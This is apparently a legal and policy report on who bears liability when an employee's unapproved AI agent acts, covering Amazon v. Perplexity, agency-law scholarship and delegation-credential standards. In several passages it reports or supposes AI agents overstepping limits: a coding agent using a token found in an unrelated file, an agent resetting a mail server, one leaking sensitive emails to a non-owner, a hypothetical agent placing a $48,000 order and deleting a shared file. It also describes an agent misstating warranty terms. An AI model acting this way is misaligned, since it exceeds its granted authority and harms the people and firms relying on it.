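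Vercel would answer that a skilled criminal caused the loss after a security failure at another company. That defense does not always work, because many security measures exist to stop criminals. Vercel could also point out that the attacker read variables that customers had not protected with the "sensitive" setting. A customer would reply that this setting should have been the default. Vercel introduced stronger defaults after the breach, but US federal courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof of earlier negligence.

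Many customers would also have trouble proving a loss. Suppose Vercel tells a small online shop to replace its keys, so the shop pays a contractor $8,000 to do it, and no thief ever uses the old ones. The shop's loss is purely financial, and its contract with Vercel may limit what it can recover.

If somebody did break into the shop's database, the loss is clearer, but the shop has to trace it to the April theft. Vercel could suggest another cause, because it found a small number of customer accounts with signs of compromise that appeared to be separate from the incident.

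### Amazon's case against a shopping agent

The Vercel employee gave a tool access to the employer's own systems. An AI agent may also use an employee's login on another company's system, such as a supplier's ordering portal. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading case on whether the user's permission is enough for this kind of access. The case involved an AI agent, but the users were shoppers rather than employees, so it applies to the coordinator by analogy.

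Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. The browser has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon at the user's request. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store, and repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to have Comet signal when a user had activated the Assistant, because such a signal would have made the Assistant easy for Amazon to block.

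Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, and lets a victim sue if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held that a platform may withdraw a third party's access even if users have shared their logins, and that continued access after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorized.

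Judge Maxine Chesney of the Northern District of California sided with Amazon in March 2026, though she had indicated that the case was close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, a customer who lets an AI agent use her account cannot authorize it on Amazon's behalf.

Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's protected systems and required the company to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

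### The appeal

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Smith (2026), writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, concluded that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers. The CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person or an organization, and he considered the Assistant a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The user entered Amazon's systems, with the Assistant's help. The court did not decide whether a user's permission is enough.

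Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes this as a question of first impression, meaning no earlier decision had settled it. *Power Ventures* did not settle it because the court assumed, without discussion, that Power had accessed Facebook. Smith also relied on the rule that courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. He noted that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

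McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalled calling Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort". That seems harsh, given how little case law on AI agents she had to work with. Smith's answer also has a difficulty, because the user may have typed a single sentence while Perplexity's servers worked out how to act on it. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, argued that the court had ignored evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes the group's complaint of "profound uncertainty" about when the operator of an AI agent is responsible for it.

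Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on August 18 to rehear the case with more judges, according to Yona. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that on September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity and left the August ruling in place. The August ruling sent the lawsuit back to the trial court, so Amazon has lost the injunction, but the case is still undecided.

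The ruling is also narrow. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, and whether a developer with more control over its software would count as gaining access. He added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* suggests that such terms may now become more important for websites.

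Another lawsuit may test how far a developer is responsible for agents under its own control. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a suit over a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", and OpenAI calls the suit without merit. The agents were OpenAI's own, so a ruling would not settle when an employer is responsible for an agent that an employee installed.

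### The coordinator's AI agent on a supplier's portal

Suppose a supplier has given the coordinator a login to its ordering portal, and her AI agent uses it to check stock every ten minutes. Smith's reasoning would help the maker of her software, but only because, under that reasoning, the user is the one who gains access. So the supplier could ask whether the coordinator herself had permission to enter the portal this way.

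An employee's consent does not make an AI agent's access to another company's systems lawful, and neither does her employer's, because her employer can only give permission for its own systems. Her manager's written approval of the agent would, however, make it harder for her employer to deny responsibility for what she did.

What the supplier has told its users matters more. If the portal's terms do not mention automated tools, she has probably done nothing wrong. If they forbid such tools, the supplier could cancel her login and, if the terms bind the company, sue it for breach of contract.

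A CFAA claim based only on the portal's terms would be harder to win. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not violated the CFAA by searching a database he was allowed to use, even though his purpose was forbidden. The coordinator is also allowed to use the portal. And Smith thought it unlikely that Congress would have exposed individual Comet users to criminal liability on the facts before him.

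Her position is much worse if the supplier tells the company in writing that no AI agent may enter the portal and cancels her login, and she then connects the agent through a colleague's account. Power Ventures was liable because it continued after a warning, and Smith distinguished that decision without overruling it. The supplier would still need $5,000 in losses. Amazon counted the hours its employees spent on tools to block Comet, but Smith did not decide whether such costs qualify. If a court applied the ordinary rules on vicarious liability to the CFAA, the company might be liable too, since checking stock was part of her job.

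The maker's liability may depend on where the software runs. Comet ran on the user's computer, which was important to Smith's conclusion that Perplexity had not gained access. SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users' data* (2026) describes Context.ai's product as a cloud platform. A cloud-based AI agent might log in to the supplier's portal directly from its maker's servers, which would give the supplier a better argument that the maker had also entered its systems.

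The CFAA covers only intentional access. An AI agent might find an old password in the coordinator's email and use it to enter a customer's system that she had never mentioned, much as the coding agent at PocketOS used a token from an unrelated file. The customer would struggle to prove that the coordinator intended the access, so negligence would be the better claim.

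## Scholarly proposals for attributing an AI agent's acts

The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's Assistant as a tool of the shopper who used it. Legal scholars have argued since at least 1992 about whether software that acts for someone should be described that way, and about who should pay for its mistakes. Most of them write about a person or company that chose the software. The purchasing coordinator's employer did not choose the software she used, so their proposals apply to the $48,000 order largely by inference.

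### Whether software can be an agent

Kolt describes an "apparent consensus" that the common law does not recognize AI agents as legal agents. He points out that the Restatement's drafters cited only one article for this position and none of the earlier work against it. John Fischer, for example, argued in 1997 that if a business uses a computer as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike.

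The fullest case for Fischer's side is Samir Chopra and Laurence White's 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. According to Kolt, they suggested that software could be a "constructive agent". "Constructive" is a legal term for something a court treats as present although it is not, in this case the software's consent. Desai and Riedl add that Chopra and White expected the law to accept legal personhood for software as software became more independent.

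Matthew Scherer explained in 2018 why applying agency law to AI agents is attractive. Agency law already covers agents who are intelligent, use discretion and sometimes do the opposite of what the principal told them, while the law on tools such as typewriters does not.

Anthony Bellia objected in 2001 that giving bots actual authority would produce a relationship "unrecognizable as one of principal-agent", because bots only did what their programmers had told them to do and exercised no judgment. Kolt replies that such descriptions are out of date, since AI agents can now deceive people and strategically withhold information.

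Shawn Bayern's objection, from his 2021 book *Autonomous Organizations*, has held up better because it doesn't depend on what software can do. Much of agency law concerns the agent's own liability, which is meaningless if the agent is not a legal person. Bayern concludes that agency law "needlessly complicates" the response to an algorithm's unexpected acts. He is still open to giving software a legal role. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports his argument that existing US statutes already let an algorithm direct a limited liability company through the company's operating agreement.

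Chopra and White's theory would help the supplier little unless the company found out about the software and let it keep operating. The usual objection to the theory is that software cannot consent to act for anyone. Constructive agency is a workable reply if the principal chose the software, but an agency relationship also needs the principal's consent, and the coordinator's employer never gave it. A court that invented consent for both sides would make the company a principal against its will. If the software is anyone's agent, it is most naturally the coordinator's, and the supplier would still have to show that she could bind the company.

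Kolt mentions a compromise that also draws on Chopra and White, under which the case for applying agency law grows stronger as the software becomes more autonomous. That would be awkward here because the coordinator could set her AI agent to ask her before every purchase or never to ask, so the law that applied to her employer would depend on a setting the employer could not see.

### Agency law as a guide

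Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" for finding the problems AI agents cause, without taking a side on whether it applies to them directly. In his main example, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user doesn't say which platform to use, what to sell or how to market it. A human agent would have to interpret the instruction reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt thinks AI agents will need to behave similarly, and one way to achieve this is to train them to be uncertain about what the user wants. He doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents will work, because a fine or a bonus may not change how software behaves, and software can act too quickly for ordinary supervision.

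He proposes three principles instead. *Inclusivity* means AI agents should serve wider social interests as well as their users'. *Visibility* covers measures such as real-time monitoring, logs, and identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved. *Liability* means dividing responsibility among the businesses and people who design, operate and use AI agents. He would look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. Relevant evidence includes access to safety-test results and the ability to change how the software works.

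These two criteria conflict for the $48,000 order. The coordinator could have prevented it by requiring the software to ask first, but she probably can't pay. Her employer can pay and controlled the email account, but it had no access to test results and could not change the software's settings. The developer could have built in a spending limit. Kolt does not rank the criteria, so his proposal can be used to identify the candidates but not to choose among them.

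In discussing the standard of care, Kolt notes that agency law expects more of agents with special skills, which suggests a higher standard for an AI agent built for a particular field. Oddly, a general-purpose assistant that the coordinator installed herself might then face a lower standard than purchasing software her employer had bought and tested. Kolt sees a related risk that well-resourced developers might avoid building specialized agents to escape the higher standard.

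Desai and Riedl criticize Kolt for neglecting the outsiders who make contracts through agents, and for offering principles too general for engineers to build from. The first complaint is fair, since Kolt's section on liability covers harm and hardly mentions contracts. Desai and Riedl treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and look for technical ways to do both.

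Online commerce already has some safeguards. A seller's website usually requires proof of identity and a means of payment, so an order above the buyer's credit limit fails. Riedl and Desai add that a bank can often reverse a mistaken card payment. They also recommend training AI agents to disclose whom they act for and to be loyal to the user. An agent would be disloyal, for instance, if it bought an item for $450 instead of $425 because the agent's maker had a deal with the more expensive seller.

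These safeguards suit a shopper with a credit card better than they suit the coordinator. Her AI agent ordered by email from a supplier that sends invoices, so no card limit applied and no bank could undo the order. Riedl and Desai acknowledge that an AI agent may make promises before any system checks who is behind it. Disclosure might have helped, because a supplier who learned that software had placed the order would have had a reason to call. But the software could disclose only that it was buying for the company, and the supplier needed to know whether the coordinator had authority to buy, which the software could not confirm.

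Riedl and Desai also describe the *warranty of authority*, under which someone who makes a contract for a principal implicitly promises that she has the power to do so. If she doesn't, the other side can sue her for its loss. The coordinator may therefore owe the supplier money even if her employer owes nothing. Riedl and Desai conclude that outsiders do not have to verify an agent's authority. That overstates the protection, since a claim for $48,000 against an employee may be worth very little.

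### Objective standards for the people behind the software

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from a different problem. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, and AI agents don't have intentions in the way people do. If nobody else intended the harm, the people who use AI might escape liability. Ayres and Balkin would therefore rely on objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. They would also have the law presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, according to Desai and Riedl.

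Ayres and Balkin want the law on AI software to concentrate on "the people and companies that design, deploy, offer and use it". The software itself would not be responsible. Kolt quotes their principle that nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care "by substituting an AI agent for a human agent".

This could help the supplier whose order file disappeared, even if the coordinator had set up the software carefully. Under Ayres and Balkin's principle, a court could ask whether a reasonable human assistant would have deleted the file. The company could reply, however, that it was the coordinator who substituted software for a person, without permission. American employers are often not vicariously liable for an unauthorized human helper, and treating the software like a human helper would give the company the same defense.

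Their proposal makes less difference to the $48,000 order because the test for apparent authority is already objective.

Desai and Riedl object that asking software not to be negligent anthropomorphizes it, though they accept that Ayres and Balkin ultimately hold people responsible. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to talk about an AI agent's intentions. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies, and propose factors for deciding when a particular legal rule should treat such conduct as intentional. They treat whether software is a legal person as a separate question. In their view, attributing its acts through agency law achieves the practical effects of personhood without making it a person.

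Their approach could matter for the false statement about the warranty. Fraud was a poor fit because the coordinator did not know what the software had written. But if the AI agent had the correct warranty terms available and misstated them to stop the customer complaining, a court that treated this as intentional might find that the statement was a lie. The customer would presumably still have to attribute that lie to the company through the coordinator's authority or her job.

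### The developer's influence

When an employee installs an AI agent, its developers also shape what it does. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" because they have persistent and extensive but hidden influence over software that supposedly acts for its user. She argues that agency law has no adequate way to deal with them and that their presence undermines the law's goals. She would adapt agency law to account for developers rather than abandon it.

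Cheong, Hua and colleagues are more pessimistic about the analogy in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, even in a long chain of delegation. But an AI agent's behavior depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who built the product and the user who gives it a task. The user can't see or change most of what the others have done.

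They also argue that AI agents cannot perform the four main duties of a human agent (loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience). They cite a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues in which an AI agent handed over 124 emails containing sensitive data such as Social Security numbers to someone who was not its owner, after that person made the request sound urgent. Another AI agent reset a whole mail server to delete one email. Better models may make such failures rarer, but they will not reduce the number of companies that influence the software.

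A disloyal human agent can still bind a principal if the agent had apparent authority. The objection that software cannot owe loyalty is therefore a weak reason to deny the claim of a supplier who reasonably relied on the company's own conduct. It is a good reason for the coordinator's employer to ban the software, because disloyal software is a serious problem for the person relying on it.

An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, considers whether software could be a subagent of the company that provides it. It rejects the idea because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal, and because a developer's instructions to the software override the user's. It concludes that the only plausible option is to treat the provider as the agent and make it fully responsible for what the software does. The paper also argues that vicarious liability fits AI badly, because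 courts often ask whether an employee was pursuing personal purposes, and software ordinarily has none. It suggests that it would be more natural to treat everything the software does as within the scope of its employment by the provider.

The later version is less definite. Cheong and colleagues now argue that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. They suggest strict liability for certain kinds of harm and shifting the burden of proof when the defendant controls the evidence. The supplier would welcome either, since a developer may have far more money than the coordinator.

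Neither version deals with an employer that never agreed to the software, and adding such an employer makes the argument harder. The developer would point out that the coordinator gave its product access to a company account and, if true, that she turned off the purchase confirmation. There may also be no developer worth suing. OpenClaw, for instance, is free and open-source, and the company that trained the model behind it may have had no part in the rest of the agent. A supplier could be left with a shadow principal that has no more money than the employee.

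### The cheapest way to prevent the order

*Agency Law and Contract Formation* (Rasmusen, 2003) uses economics to analyze contracts that human agents make by mistake. Its argument applies to AI agents by analogy, but it is useful here because it compares the company's precautions with the supplier's.

In his model, a buyer uses an agent to purchase something from a supplier. Suppose the goods are worth *V* to the buyer and cost the supplier *C* to produce. The agent costs *a*. The buyer spends *p* on preventing mistakes and the supplier spends *s*. The probability of a mistaken order is *f*(*p*, *s*), which falls as either side takes more care, though each extra dollar helps less than the last. A mistake reduces the value of the goods by *X*. The total gain from the deal, shared between the two sides, is:

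*V* − *C* − *f*(*p*, *s*)*X* − *a* − *p* − *s*

As long as the buyer keeps using an agent, the law can change this total only by changing how much care each side takes. The supplier has no reason to check anything if mistaken contracts always bind the buyer, and the buyer has no reason to supervise its agent if they never do. Splitting the loss gives both sides some incentive to take care, but not enough.

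Rasmusen therefore falls back on a simpler rule from tort law, which places the loss on the *least-cost avoider*, the party who could have prevented the mistake more cheaply. He leaves the agent out of the comparison because agents usually can't pay or have disappeared.

He argues that the rules on authority mostly follow this principle already. If the manager of a grocery store orders too much fruit, the owner must pay, because the owner chose the manager and can instruct and monitor him. A business that fires its sales agent without telling anyone remains bound to a customer who knew the agent worked there, but not to a stranger who relied only on the agent's word, because warning every possible customer would cost too much.

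In *Butler v. Maples*, a US Supreme Court case from 1869, an agent bought 144 bales of cotton at 40 cents a pound although his principal had told him to pay an average of 30. Fire destroyed 90 of the bales before they could be loaded onto a boat. The principal had to pay because, according to Rasmusen, the seller could not practically have stopped to ask about the agent's secret instructions.

A supplier today can telephone the buyer to check an order, but whether it should depends partly on how well it knows the buyer. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 500 first orders of this size is a mistake, each mistake wastes $12,000, and a $15 call to the buyer's finance department would catch nine mistakes in ten. The expected loss is $24 per order, and the call would save $21.60 of it, so the supplier should call. With a regular customer, perhaps one order in 5,000 is a mistake, and the call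 would save only $2.16, less than the call costs. It would probably be cheaper for the company to tell its regular suppliers once that the coordinator's limit is $5,000.

That matches the likely result under apparent authority, where a new supplier with only an email probably loses and one that has filled six similar orders probably wins. The company's ignorance of the AI agent matters less than one might expect because, although it could not choose or instruct software it did not know about, it could choose and train the coordinator, restrict outside access to her email, and require a purchase order number for anything over $5,000. The purchase order requirement works equally well whether the mistaken order comes from an employee or from software.

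The argument is weaker in one respect for AI agents than for human ones. Rasmusen compared only two parties because a human agent has no manufacturer. With an AI agent, the cheapest precaution might be a developer's default setting that requires approval before the software spends more than a few hundred dollars.

### When the software exceeds its authority

Simon Chesterman objected in his 2021 book *We, the Robots?* that agency law stops being useful just when AI becomes most troublesome. He pointed out that a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, so the principal could escape liability for software that has gone beyond its user's control. Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, worried that if liability depends on control, businesses would have an incentive not to control their software, because they could then avoid liability.

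Chesterman's objection is stronger for contracts than for torts. A company can escape a contract that nobody had actual or apparent authority to make, whether a person or a program made it, and the supplier can at least check for authority before shipping. In tort, lack of authority is a much weaker defense. It did not protect Western Union when its messenger took the forbidden bicycle. Kolt also points out that a principal can be liable for its own negligent supervision even if the agent's act was unauthorized.

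Oliver's worry is more serious when employees install the software. A company that avoids finding out about an AI agent can't ratify its acts, because ratification requires knowledge. The proposals covered here rarely discuss unapproved AI agents, but Blycha and colleagues address this problem directly. They believe that such agents are already in use at most organizations, often without the directors' knowledge, though they give no figures. Directors must take reasonable steps to inform themselves about their company, so Blycha and colleagues think directors ought to know about harm from unapproved agents even if they don't.

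A supplier could use this argument to show that the company supervised its staff carelessly. It would help less with the $48,000 order, because directors generally owe these duties to the company, and knowing in general that employees use AI agents is not the same as knowing about a particular purchase.

### Acts that nobody could foresee

Calling an AI agent a tool raises the opposite concern, that its user will be responsible for acts she could not have predicted. DeMott accepted that result for simple programs, but it seems harsher when the software can decide to buy $48,000 of stock.

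For torts such as negligence, the concern is partly mistaken. The user of a tool is normally liable only if she was careless, and it is not careless to miss a danger that no reasonable person would have foreseen. This rule disadvantages the victim rather than the user. Kolt wonders whether foreseeability should be required at all for software whose behavior is so hard to predict.

Blycha and colleagues reply that courts ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have foreseen exactly how it would happen. There are now public reports of AI agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions. On this reasoning, a user cannot defend herself by arguing that AI is unpredictable, because that was part of the risk she knew about. This is convincing for a deleted file, but less so if she installed software to sort her email and it started buying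 things.

Foreseeability offers even less protection in contract. Blycha and colleagues cite *Quoine v. B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore decision on automated trading, in which a business had to accept the consequences of its algorithm's conduct although no human had authorized or foreseen the particular transactions. One judge dissented, and they draw on that dissent to argue that attributing a programmer's intention to software becomes increasingly artificial as the software's behavior departs from what the operator expected. The case is only an analogy for the coordinator's employer, since the business there had deployed the algorithm itself.

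The unfairness is greatest for the coordinator. If the order counts as her act, she may have to compensate the supplier under the warranty of authority for a purchase she never requested. Her best answer comes from Lee's argument and that of Cheong and colleagues, because the developer also influenced what the software did. But she will have trouble persuading anyone that her employer should share the loss, because it had forbidden or never approved the tool.

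### Who bears the loss on the $48,000 order

None of these authors discusses an order like the coordinator's. The middle column below gives each author's general argument, and the last column is inference. Except where the table mentions a regular supplier, it assumes that the supplier is new, had only her email to rely on, and has lost money because the company promptly rejected the goods.

| View | Author's statement | Inference for the order |
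|---|---|---|
| Kolt | Liability should reflect who could prevent the harm and who can remedy it | Unclear, because the company has the money but had less control over the software |
| Desai and Riedl | Agency law applies to software only by analogy | The supplier, with a claim against the coordinator |
| Ayres and Balkin | Objective standards should apply to the people and companies behind AI | The supplier, with a claim against the coordinator, unless the company also counts as a user |
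| Gervais and Nay | The law can attribute AI conduct without making AI a person | The supplier, unless the coordinator had authority |
| Lee | Agency law must adapt to developers' hidden influence | The developer might share the loss |
| Cheong and colleagues | Liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk | Probably the developer, or the company if its controls were poor |
| Chopra and White | Software could be a constructive agent | The supplier, because the software would be the coordinator's agent and she lacked authority |
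| Bellia and Bayern | Agency law is a poor fit for software | The supplier, with a claim against the coordinator |
| Rasmusen | The party who could prevent the mistake most cheaply should bear the loss | A new supplier, but the company if the supplier is a regular one |

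## Designing delegation so that authority can be checked

The supplier that received the $48,000 order had no quick way to learn that the purchasing coordinator could spend only $5,000. It could have learned this from a *delegation credential*, a digitally signed record of who authorized an AI agent, for what, and until when. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) describes how such credentials might work. They are meant to let an outsider verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted what the agent is trying to do.

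### How the credential works

The proposal extends OAuth, the system behind the "Allow" button, and OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that lets one website confirm a user's identity to another. The business that confirms it, such as Google, is called the OpenID provider. If the coordinator's company had approved her AI agent, she could have set it up in three steps:

1. She logs in to the provider, which issues an *ID token*, a signed statement of who she is.
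2. She registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own *agent-ID token*, which contains a unique identifier and can also describe what the agent can and cannot do.
3. She signs a *delegation token*, which refers to the other two tokens and states what the agent may do and when the permission ends. It can also include a web address where outsiders can check whether she has withdrawn the permission.

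When an order arrives, the supplier's system checks the signature on the delegation token and confirms through the provider that the other two tokens are genuine. Changing the spending limit would invalidate the signature, and attaching the token to a different agent would break the reference. The system then compares the order with the limits.

In a dispute about authority, the signature on the delegation token matters most. In the basic version the coordinator signs it, which proves that she authorized the software but not that her employer authorized her. A $50,000 limit that she wrote in herself would carry no more legal weight than an email signed "authorized purchasing manager". In some of South and colleagues' examples, an organization delegates instead. For purchases, the company should issue the token from its own identity system, which could reject any limit higher than the one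 it has on file for her.

### From a written limit to an access rule

The company's instruction would probably start as a sentence such as "The agent may order warehouse supplies up to $5,000." South and colleagues think such sentences are too unreliable to be the only safeguard, because an AI agent can misread them and an attacker can trick it into ignoring them. They propose using a language model to translate the sentence into a structured rule, which a person reviews and ordinary software then enforces. In their example, a user lets an agent read and change the folders for one project but not the financial folders, and the model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders.

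The review is important because a short sentence leaves many details unspecified. The $5,000 might apply to each order or to each item, and it might or might not include shipping. South and colleagues concede that reviewers can miss translation errors, especially in long policies.

They distinguish *resource scoping*, which limits the files, accounts and tools an agent can use, from *task scoping*, which limits the jobs it can do. They would rely mainly on resource scoping because ordinary software can enforce it exactly. This works well for a database but badly for email, because permission to send messages lets the agent place both a $48 order and a $48,000 order. To enforce a spending limit, the company needs a system that reads the amount, such as its own purchasing software or the supplier's ordering system.

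### A $5,000 credential and a $48,000 order

Suppose the company issues a credential on March 1 that lets the agent place orders of up to $5,000 each for 30 days. The supplier's system would treat three orders as follows:

| Check | $4,800 on March 12 | $48,000 on March 12 | $4,800 on April 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the company's signature genuine? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the credential belong to this agent? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
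| Is the credential still in force? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is the amount within the limit? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |

South and colleagues note that the scheme sometimes depends on the other side to enforce the limits, which makes that side's reliability "a critical point of failure". For contracts, the law still gives the company some protection if the other side fails to do so. If the supplier's system ignored the limit and shipped the goods, the supplier could hardly claim a reasonable belief that the agent could spend $48,000, because the company's own credential showed that it could not.

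The two businesses could strengthen this by agreeing in their supply contract to check credentials. South and colleagues compare such a check to an agreed security procedure under UETA. If the company follows the procedure and the supplier does not, the company may be able to avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught.

A limit per order doesn't limit total spending. Ten orders of $4,800 in March also add up to $48,000, and each would pass every check. A monthly cap would help if all the orders went to one supplier, but if the agent split them among ten, no supplier would see the total. Someone has to keep a running total that all the suppliers can consult.

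### Payment schemes and standards in 2026

This work has gone furthest in card payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called mandates. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for passwordless login, explains that a mandate starts as "open", containing the user's conditions, such as a budget. It becomes "closed" once it authorizes a specific amount for a specific purchase, and the user need not be present at that point. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, provides evidence that lets a merchant or bank check for itself what the user approved.

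Google and Mastercard have contributed both of these to the FIDO Alliance, which announced its work on AI agents on April 28 (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the two contributions as a foundation that its members will evaluate and develop further.

EMVCo (2026), which maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, published a draft framework on September 1 that addresses the problem of the ten small orders. The draft proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where the businesses involved in a payment could register and look up what a consumer had authorized, including a cumulative budget. EMVCo took comments until September 30. According to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*, six card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, own EMVCo, but the draft creates no new requirements for subscription merchants.

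In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, points to Mastercard's Agent Pay, which already supports travel and retail purchases by AI agents. He also sees "hesitation every time the stakes get high enough to matter", and blames the lack of a reliable way to confirm that a person approved the purchase. His organization wants to write the standards for doing so, which gives him an interest in that diagnosis, but the coordinator's supplier would probably agree with it.

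More general standards are further off. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains OAuth, and its OAuth group's new charter, IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), commits the group to developing ways to authorize automated agents, including agents that work across several organizations. On June 1, three days before the charter's date, the group discussed how to handle the proposals it was receiving. IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record that one participant, George Fletcher, had found 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, more than he could process even with AI. Seven dealt with how delegation itself should work. Another participant complained about seeing many solutions without agreement on the problem, and a third expected some changes to take nearly a decade.

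The drafts also disagree about how much needs to change. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards instead of defining new protocols, and another IETF group has since adopted it as a basis for its own draft. An August draft on the IETF's site (2026) instead identifies "fundamental mismatches" between the current version of OAuth and what AI agents need.

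In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still asking basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how an organization should issue and revoke the agent's keys (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned demonstration project. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and invites more.

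None of the card schemes would have caught the coordinator's emailed order. A company that wants its suppliers to check credentials for such orders will have to arrange that with them directly. It can do most of what follows without waiting for a standard.

### Tell suppliers the limit

A private limit on an employee's authority does not defeat apparent authority. Edison's record company had to pay its singers despite such a limit. The coordinator's employer should therefore state the limit where the supplier will see it before shipping, such as in a credential or a letter to regular suppliers. National Auto Lenders won its case with little more than emails that told its vendor who could accept new terms.

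Disclosing the spending limit to suppliers can raise the prices they quote. A supplier that knows the coordinator can spend $5,000 may quote $4,900 for goods it would have sold for $4,000. The company could avoid this by keeping the limit on its own server and letting the supplier check only whether a particular order is within it. Verifiable Intent has a related feature that gives a merchant and a card issuer different views of the same authorization, which Kaushik calls selective disclosure.

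### Reject unwanted orders quickly

The company needs to hear about a bad order early, before it does something that could ratify the order, such as keeping the goods or failing to object. Suppliers should send order confirmations to the finance department as well as to the coordinator, because her AI agent reads her inbox and might file a confirmation away before she sees it. The company should also name someone who can reject an order the same day, and tell warehouse staff not to unpack goods that have no purchase order number.

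Revoking the credential stops later orders but does not cancel one the supplier has already accepted, so the company still has to write to the supplier.

Good records help the company show what its managers knew and when. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe that existing audit systems often capture isolated events without consistently showing who delegated what or how the permission changed. A log might show that the coordinator's account sent an email, but the company also needs to know which agent wrote it, which credential the agent used, and who approved that credential.

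The same records can help the supplier. If they show that a manager read an alert about the order on Monday and the company sold the stock on Friday, the supplier has good evidence of ratification. This is a reason to act on alerts rather than to stop keeping records, since without records the company would have trouble proving that its managers didn't know about the order.

### Make an administrator approve access

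A company that has long tolerated outside apps may have given its staff implied authority to connect more. That is much harder to argue if every request to connect an app goes to an administrator.

The approval should state what it is for. When an administrator lets an AI agent read and send the coordinator's email, he approves only access to email, but the coordinator or the vendor might later argue that he approved purchases too. IT administrators rarely have authority over purchasing, so the coordinator's manager should approve any spending.

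South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users who see too many requests grant them without reading them, and suggest fixed rules for routine cases and human approval for rare or sensitive ones. An administrator with 200 requests a week would probably also stop reading them. The company could automatically allow tools that only read a calendar, and review any request for permission to send messages, delete files or export data. It might let the coordinator's agent prepare orders but require her to send them.

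### Back the ban with technical controls

After the *juris* judgment, a company in the EU needs technical controls to back up its written ban. South and colleagues describe, for example, an agent that analyzes an organization's internal data. Its credential lets it read from certain systems but not change anything, and limits how quickly it can make requests.

If the coordinator's agent had been limited to reading 50 customer records a day, with a credential that expired after 30 days, it could have copied at most 1,500 of the 3,000 records before somebody had to renew the credential. Read-only access to the shared order file would have prevented the agent from deleting it. South and colleagues also suggest separate credentials for work and private tasks, so that a system can refuse an agent that tries to use work documents for personal business.

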